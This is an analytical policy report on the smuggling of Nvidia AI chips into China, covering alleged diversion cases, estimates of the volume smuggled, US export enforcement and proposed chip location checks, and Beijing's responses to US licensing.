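In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that, at the men's direction, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth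 of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their end user and sent many of them to China. The men also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Supermicro's auditors, and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but prosecutors put a figure on only part of that, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, $510 million would be about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. Since the indictment alleges that most of the servers reached China, the allegations are consistent with anything from about 70,000 H100e, half the total, to all 141,000.

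The buyer grew quickly. It was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases, according to Fortune (2026). According to the indictment, the buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export control laws. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says that it is cooperating and that the men's actions broke its policies.

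### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips Alibaba uses in Malaysia, also has data centres in Indonesia. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. Renting chips to Chinese companies was lawful at the time, so the fact that Megaspeed did so is not evidence of smuggling.

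Suspicion of Megaspeed comes mainly from the gap between the number of GPUs it imported and the number Nvidia found. Bloomberg found from customs data that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most of them appear to be Blackwell chips. These chips could also be in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone to China.

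A federal indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 makes more direct allegations and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the Supermicro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. The indictment charges Shao, who is a fugitive, along with Liaw and Chang, but not Megaspeed.

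Supermicro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and told him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. At the common eight GPUs per server, the order would total more than 8,000 GPUs. If the servers went to China without passing through Malaysia or Indonesia, they would not appear in Bloomberg's customs figures and would add to the missing 50,000.

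Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is conducting an internal inquiry. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed but would investigate further. His testimony makes smuggling harder to deny but does not indicate its scale.

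### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, was a much smaller dealer than Supermicro's alleged customer. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The three counts, which remain allegations, are smuggling, conspiracy to violate export control laws and conspiracy to launder money.

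Prosecutors say Lui and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents about who would use them. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods, so it is suspicious that they paid Earthmade this much.

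In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If that price was typical, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 GPUs at eight per server. The alleged shipments ended in 2024, but the charges became public only in October 2026, so even large schemes can stay out of public view for years.

### Smaller purchases in public records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched government and trade records for evidence of smuggled chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

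C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the value of the purchases in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher. Its findings are better evidence of who buys smuggled chips and how the chips travel than of the size of the trade.

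Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes a Bloomberg report, based on tax invoices, that Sharetronic, a Chinese server company, obtained about 300 servers with restricted chips and sold them within China to a subsidiary for $92 million. Bloomberg could not establish where the servers came from.

Sellers also advertise restricted chips online. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have listed the same chips, since many share distributors.

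### Epoch AI's estimate from diversion

Epoch AI estimated the total amount of smuggling in April 2026 by two methods. The first starts with chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing. In simplified form:

*S* = *A* × *r* / *q*

- *S* is the computing power smuggled into China.
- *A* is the computing power in all known allegations.
- *r* is the share of *A* that really reached China.
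- *q* is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light.

The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e through 2025. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that, so the estimate depends heavily on two cases that no court has decided.

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender often uncover earlier shipments. Its 90% range is 10% to 80%, although a note in the same paper gives the upper bound as 60%.

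This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e. A detection rate of 25% implies that about 132,000 H100e, a little under half of the alleged total, really reached China. The table repeats the calculation with other detection rates.

| Detection rate | Smuggled H100e if every allegation is true | Smuggled H100e after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
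| 80% | 350,000 | 165,000 |

Uncertainty about detection alone therefore changes the estimate by a factor of eight. The last column is close to Epoch AI's 90% interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI nevertheless says smuggling almost certainly exceeded 300,000 H100e, which seems too confident because its own diversion estimate allows for much lower figures.

### The estimate from resale

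The second method estimates how many chips dealers sell inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the ends of each range and taking the square root gives a middle value of about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 143,000. A few very large dealers could make the total much higher, so this method has a longer upper tail. Its median estimate through 2025 is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

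Epoch AI combines the methods by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion. This gives a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is close to the higher of the two inputs because very high draws raise an average more than very low draws reduce it. For example, the average of 200,000 and 2 million is 1.1 million.

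Averaging the two methods also narrows the interval, but this is justified only if their errors are independent. The methods share some evidence. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and some servers that reporters saw on sale in mid-2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The combined interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

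CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. A ChinaTalk analyst built on that work to produce an estimate that also covers 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 chips, 103,000 H100e | 169,000 chips, 159,000 H100e |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 chips, 312,000 H100e | 280,000 chips, 480,000 H100e |
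| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 378,000 chips, 452,000 H100e | 466,000 chips, 663,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in computing power. Epoch AI assumes that newer models made up more of the trade, with Blackwell chips accounting for about half of the 2025 total. The *Financial Times* and the Supermicro indictment support this assumption.

The three estimates agree within their wide margins. ChinaTalk's 90% interval, for example, runs from 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or their sales, all three estimates share the error.

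### What smuggled chips lack

Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A company that pays double gets half as much computing power for its money. Three large deals on Epoch AI's list, worth $103 million, $120 million and $230 million, each work out to about $50,000 per chip. Prices vary, however. In September 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that at least some models were plentiful.

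Buyers also lose the manufacturer's support. Nvidia said in 2025 that it services only authorised products. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small, independent Chinese companies repairing restricted Nvidia chips. They can fix or replace faulty parts, but they cannot offer Nvidia's help with designing and tuning a cluster of thousands of chips.

Large clusters of matching chips are the hardest to buy this way. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Under the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4, a cluster of 2,000 H100s would need about 20 years for a training run of that size. Small batches are much more useful for inference than for training.

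The Supermicro case is a possible exception. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly reached China in spring 2025 would have made a cluster of about 29,000 H100e if they had all gone to one developer. That cluster could finish the same run in about 500 days. Prosecutors describe several brokers and customers, so the servers were probably more scattered.

### When legal sales stop

Chinese developers want Nvidia chips partly because domestic alternatives are scarce and harder to use. CNAS counted 22 notable models with known training hardware that were developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. When a lawful source of Nvidia chips disappears, some of its customers will pay smugglers instead.

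The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 is the best test of this so far. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in the following three months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. China had imported about 220,000 H100e of H20s over roughly the previous five quarters, or 44,000 a quarter. The smuggled chips therefore matched the lost imports in arithmetic speed but replaced only about an eighth of the memory bandwidth, so they were much poorer substitutes when used for inference.

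These figures do not show how much smuggling the ban caused. Epoch AI estimates that about 52,000 H100e had already entered China illegally in the last quarter of 2024. Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not lawfully import even before the ban, became widely available at about the same time. The alleged Supermicro shipments also peaked just before the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for large orders in Southeast Asia, which may have encouraged smugglers to hurry. Epoch AI's model cannot isolate the ban's effect, because it assumes that the largest dealers could sell more during the ban.

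Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025. But Beijing then discouraged purchases of the H20, and it is unclear whether smuggling picked up again. Allowing H200 exports could also reduce smuggling, but only if Beijing lets companies buy the chips, and it would do little to reduce demand for Blackwell chips. Even if smuggling fell, China's computing power might not, since lawful imports could easily exceed the smuggled chips they replaced.

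The November 2026 limits on overseas rental are likely to increase demand for smuggled chips. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia cannot lawfully import them, so it has more reason to pay smugglers' prices.

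## Enforcement and checking where chips are

Smuggling AI chips is so profitable that smugglers will keep trying unless they stand a good chance of getting caught. BIS, which has to catch them, has fewer than 300 enforcement positions to police all the products it controls. Some members of Congress and researchers therefore want technical checks that can confirm a chip's location without a visit.

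### Powers before and after a sale

Before a sale, BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Its 2024 workload was over 45,000 applications, worth more than $500 billion, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). Reviews then slowed amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026).

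Sellers have to do much of the checking themselves. In its guidance, BIS tells them to look for "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. A seller that notices one must ask further questions, and it must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

These duties weaken as chips are resold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips. A foreign reseller is liable under US law, but prosecutors need another government's help to arrest anyone abroad. Export rules also do little to stop a Chinese company's agent from buying chips inside the United States. The CyberScoop opinion article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling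 iceberg* (2026) calls for stricter customer checks on such sales.

After a sale, BIS agents can detain a shipment or order its return, visit the buyer abroad, demand records and arrest suspects, as Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, told the Senate. Without going to court, BIS can also fine a company or bar it from receiving American exports. The Justice Department brings criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison.

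### Budget, staff and fines

The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked for a large increase:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The 2026 budget comes to about 24 cents for every $1,000 of goods in the 2024 licence applications. The purchases in the Supermicro case alone were worth about 20 times the budget. In fiscal 2024, officers carried out just over 1,400 checks on buyers of all kinds of controlled goods in 60 countries, or roughly one check for every 32 licence applications. As of 2025, BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad.

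BIS has problems besides funding. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. In *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, a speech at a congressional hearing, Kamlager-Dove also blamed outdated computer systems.

Fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by Kessler's figures. The largest recent ones were $252 million for Applied Materials, $95 million for the chip design software company Cadence, and $36 million for Bosch. None of the three cases concerned AI chips. The main chip smuggling cases have been criminal prosecutions, which take years.

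Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the maximum civil fine is too low to deter violations. It is twice the value of the transaction, or about $374,000 if that is higher. A smuggler who sells chips at 1.5 to 2 times their price makes a profit of 50 to 100% of their value, before expenses. A fine of twice the value cancels that profit on average only if the chance of being fined is at least 25 to 50%. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about 25% of chip smuggling, and not every detected shipment leads to a fine. A shell company can also close before it pays. Smugglers therefore have more reason to fear prison than fines, while an established company such as Supermicro also has to worry about losing its suppliers and customers.

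### Why end-use statements and announced visits fail

Exporters often ask a buyer to sign a statement saying where the chips will go and what they are for. A dishonest buyer can lie, and a shell company can produce records to support the lie. Even an honest statement describes only what the buyer intends at the time of the sale. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

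Visits are more reliable, but an operator with advance notice can prepare for them. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the defendants put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on replica servers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Switching on a few machines would have shown the inspector that they did not work. Better still, the inspector could verify a running chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, because a sticker cannot reproduce that key.

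Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record what went to a company over time. Most operators do not have to keep an inventory that BIS can compare with these records.

A random sample can reveal a large diversion quickly. If a share *s* of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is:

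1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If half the chips are gone, five requests have a 97% chance of revealing that chips are missing. Reaching a 95% chance takes 29 requests if a tenth are gone, and about 300 if one in a hundred is gone.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using this principle without a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office. This would disrupt data centres very little, since they already replace faulty chips. But a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring a few chips back in time. BIS would need to set a shorter deadline or make enough requests that this becomes impractical.

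### Measuring distance by reply time

Another option is to check a chip's location over a network:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key.
2. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The random number prevents the operator from recording a reply in advance, and the signature shows which chip answered. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server in kilometres is at most:

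*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t*

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 km, because signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore this quickly cannot be in mainland China. A cautious regulator would use a limit of 1,500 km, because radio signals and light in some newer fibres travel almost 300 km per millisecond.

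Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables rarely follow a straight line and network equipment adds delay. If a chip is 300 km from the server, the cable between them is 450 km long, and equipment adds 3 milliseconds, the reply takes 7.5 milliseconds. That shows only that the chip is within 750 km. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to this limit. An error of this size hardly matters for a server in Singapore, but Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so the same reply time there would not rule out southern China. Using several servers in different locations can narrow the area.

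A fast reply can show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply is inconclusive because the network may be busy or the operator may have delayed the reply on purpose. A chip in a warehouse cannot reply at all. The check is therefore most useful if BIS keeps a register of chips and visits operators whose chips reply late or stop replying.

Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia returns the same response whether the operator rents it to a local bank or to ByteDance, so the checks cannot enforce the November 2026 rental limits. They could fail if someone extracted a chip's key or took over a landmark server.

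### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. It is part of a monitoring service that data centre operators can choose to install, and the location feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) points out that the operator controls the program and can disable or remove it. The software can help an honest company find missing chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

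If American rules required the software, its absence would at least be a warning sign. Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that it could meet such a requirement. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but not in writing, that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

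### How researchers rate the options

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten checks that they think could begin within about a year. They based the ratings on their own judgement and ran no tests.

| Check | Effectiveness | Access to the company's sites or data |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in person | High | Invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location from reply times | High | Not invasive |
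| Inspections through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Stricter customer checks by sellers | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power sold to cloud customers | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Tracing of export documents | Low | Not invasive |
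| Comparison of stated use with the buyer's business | Low | Not invasive |

The "high" ratings seem generous. A check with that rating is supposed to be hard to evade even for groups with state backing, but the paper itself describes ways to fake an inspection and to manipulate reply times. AI can also now generate a convincing live video feed, so auditors checking by video would have to give staff unpredictable instructions. The paper's advice to combine methods is more persuasive than its ratings. Reply times could provide constant, cheap monitoring, and inspectors could visit the sites where something looked wrong.

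The history of nuclear inspections supports this approach. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. The agency later began to combine inspections with a much broader range of information about each country.

Ansari reached similar conclusions in April 2026 from a review of earlier research, also without new tests. Inspections are possible now, and software location checks need engineering work but no scientific breakthrough. Tamper-resistant location hardware and remote off-switches still need research. Ansari also expects political resistance to off-switches, because many governments would refuse to let another country disable their computers.

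Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but rudimentary prototype of a reply-time check for Nvidia's H100. It shows that the basic exchange can work, but not that it would withstand a determined smuggler across thousands of sites.

### The mobile-network proposal

Rajaraman and colleagues proposed a more secure design in November 2026. They would put a 5G radio in the same package as the processor, so the reply never passes through the operator's computers. Each approved data centre would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed telephone company. A smuggler could still take a chip to China and connect it by fibre to the approved cell, but the extra distance would delay the reply.

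The system has to accept the slowest normal replies, which gives the smuggler some room. If the longest acceptable time is *T* and the fastest normal reply takes *T*₀, the length of fibre that the smuggler can hide is about:

*d* = 100 × (*T* − *T*₀)

In a computer simulation, the timing gap with ordinary 5G was about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide roughly 3,900 km of fibre. A low-delay version of 5G reduced it to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km, and the system rejected every reply that came through 300 km of fibre or more.

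The design would also disable any chip that failed the check. Disabling chips permanently would lock out too many compliant ones, because the system wrongly rejects about one normal reply in a thousand. After 1,000 checks, it would have locked 11 of 20 compliant chips. The researchers instead propose short-lived permits that a chip renews each time it passes. Under this rule, the recorded reply times would not have stopped any compliant chip for longer than one round of checking.

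These results come from a simulated cell with one chip and no other traffic, whereas a real cell might serve thousands of chips. The simulation did not include the telephone company's check that a chip is connected to the right cell. Nobody has built the hardware, and it could not be added to chips already in use.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, now part of the defence bill, would require checks on exported AI chips. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version in June with these deadlines:

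| Time after enactment | Commerce Department's duty |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on possible checks and their costs |
| 270 days | Propose rules |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and require a check on exported data centre chips |
| 2 years | Assess whether stronger checks are needed |

Under the June text, the department could choose regular inspections, a statement from a trusted company that it still controls its chips, or another reliable method instead of requiring every chip to respond to location queries. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, and waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage to foreign ones.

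*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, makes two good criticisms of the version that a House committee approved in March. That version calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so operators could prepare for them. It also gives the department a year to require the first checks, up from 180 days in the original bill of May 2025, and stronger checks might not become mandatory until four years after enactment.

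The June version was also weaker than the March one on reporting. The March version required the final rules to make companies tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, while the June version said only that the rules "may" include this duty. Without it, a company could receive a warning that chips had disappeared and not tell BIS.

### Security, trust and cost

Any new function in a chip's software can contain mistakes that hackers exploit, and the risk depends on what the function can do. A location check only has to sign a number and return it, and Nvidia's chips can already sign messages to prove their identity. An off-switch is far more dangerous, because anyone who took control of it could shut down data centres. The June text explicitly does not direct the department to require off-switches, hardware changes for location checks, or anything that would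 seriously weaken a chip's security, but it does not forbid these measures either.

Location checks may worry foreign buyers. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, hidden features that would let outsiders track or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Its security chief, David Reber, later argued against building off-switches into chips, which he distinguished from optional software that the user controls.

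The dispute shows that even a proposal for tracking can give Beijing a reason to discourage purchases. But the main purpose of location checks is to find chips diverted from other countries, so distrust in places such as Malaysia and the UAE matters more than distrust in China. Publishing the software's code would help, because buyers could see what it does and what data it sends.

Checks could also benefit those countries. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) argued that better detection of smuggling could allow looser controls and larger shipments to partners. A Malaysian company that needs a licence for every large order might accept location checks in exchange for faster approval. The June text calls for the Commerce Department to recommend such changes but does not guarantee them.

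Cost is a weak objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Even $12.5 million a year is only about $2 for each of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. Inspections and customer checks would cost more because they take people's time.

The cost to the government is also small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That estimate covers writing rules, processing licences and identifying unlicensed exporters. If the new checks produce many warnings, BIS will also need enough officers abroad to investigate them.

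## China's countermeasures

The Chinese government has responded to the US controls by turning away chips that Washington was willing to license and reserving part of the home market for Chinese chipmakers. It has also restricted exports of minerals that it controls and that foreign manufacturers need.

### Refusing the H20 and the H200

In August 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to license the H20, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had advised companies against using the chip, especially for government or national security work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

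China also resisted the H200. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Chinese customs officers were ordered to block the chip in January 2026, the same month Washington opened a route for its sale. The two governments' conditions also conflicted. The United States required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations. In April, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China.

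Beijing relented slightly in July. According to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, officials planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The first deliveries followed in August. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

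By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people quoted in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under US export rules, which may be why the chips ended up there.

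Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These sales are hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. At $2.4 billion in total, each chip would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, also described deliveries as negligible as late as July. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the sales yet, or the stockpile may be much smaller than reported.

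### Why a country short of chips turns them away

If the Hong Kong figure is right, Beijing's refusal is holding back computing power equal to about two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. An eight-GPU H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. Rhodium Group notes that China's leading developers have repeatedly said that limited computing power is a core constraint on competing with American developers.

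The refusal also does little for Huawei's sales in the short run, because a memory shortage already limits how many chips Huawei can make. In the longer run, engineers who can't get Nvidia's chips have more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's, and investors are more willing to pay for new factories if they expect the home market to stay protected.

By a rough calculation, the refusal would have to bring Huawei's expansion forward by about seven months for China to recover 600,000 H100e. This assumes that Huawei makes about 1 million H100e a year, which Epoch AI estimates it could do in 2028 with Chinese memory alone. But computing power is worth more now than later. If world sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, 600,000 H100e in 2026 would be the same share of the market as 3.75 million in 2028, which is almost four years of Huawei's output at the 2028 rate.

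Refusing the chips therefore looks like a poor way to gain computing power this decade, but it makes more sense as insurance against losing access later. Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners learned from each American reversal that Washington could withdraw access again at any time. The changes in the H20's status in 2025 would have disrupted any company that had built its data centres around the chip.

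Beijing's compromise fits this reasoning. It has allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wants companies to use domestic chips for inference. Analysts quoted by Feng call this a way to ease the training bottleneck temporarily while Chinese chipmakers catch up. Companies still want far more from Nvidia. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. These cards are less powerful and need no US licence, but Beijing could block them too.

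### Purchase rules and state funds

The government has the most control over data centres that it pays for. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had banned foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders. Jordamøn reports that Shanghai and other cities had also required state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. Private companies face softer pressure, including import approvals and electricity discounts for sites that use Chinese chips.

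The Chinese state supports chip supply through its third national semiconductor fund, launched in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, which invests in companies including SMIC and Chinese toolmakers. Purchase rules make these investments safer by guaranteeing customers for chips that would lose in open competition. Those customers face higher prices, weaker performance or both. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba placed bulk orders for Huawei's Ascend chips in spring 2026, and prices rose about 20% within weeks.

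### Nvidia's and Huawei's market shares

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. The research firm IDC put its share at 34% in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's main figures:

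| Company | Share of AI chips shipped | Chips shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | |
| Cambricon | 5% | |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | |
| Hygon | 3% | |

Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000.

These shares are based on the number of chips and can differ greatly from shares of computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's total or whether it included restricted Blackwell chips. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would amount to 678,000 H100e if all were as fast as an H200, but only about 100,000 if all were as fast as an H20. Huawei's 572,000 chips would amount to between 290,000 and 460,000 H100e, depending on the mix of models. Few H200s had reached China by then, so Huawei probably supplied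 more computing power than Nvidia did through lawful sales.

### Moving software from CUDA to CANN

Developers usually write an AI model in a framework such as PyTorch rather than programming the chip directly. The framework breaks the model into operations, such as multiplying two matrices. For each operation, it calls a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels, and programmers have been adding to its libraries since 2007. Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

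A kernel must be tailored to its chip to run fast, because chips differ in how much data they can hold close to the arithmetic units and in how they move it there. A kernel written for an H100 will not run on an Ascend, and a simple translation may run slowly. A model built from standard operations is fairly easy to move because CANN already includes the kernels it needs. Leading developers write many of their own kernels to save computing power, and they have to rewrite these for the Ascend.

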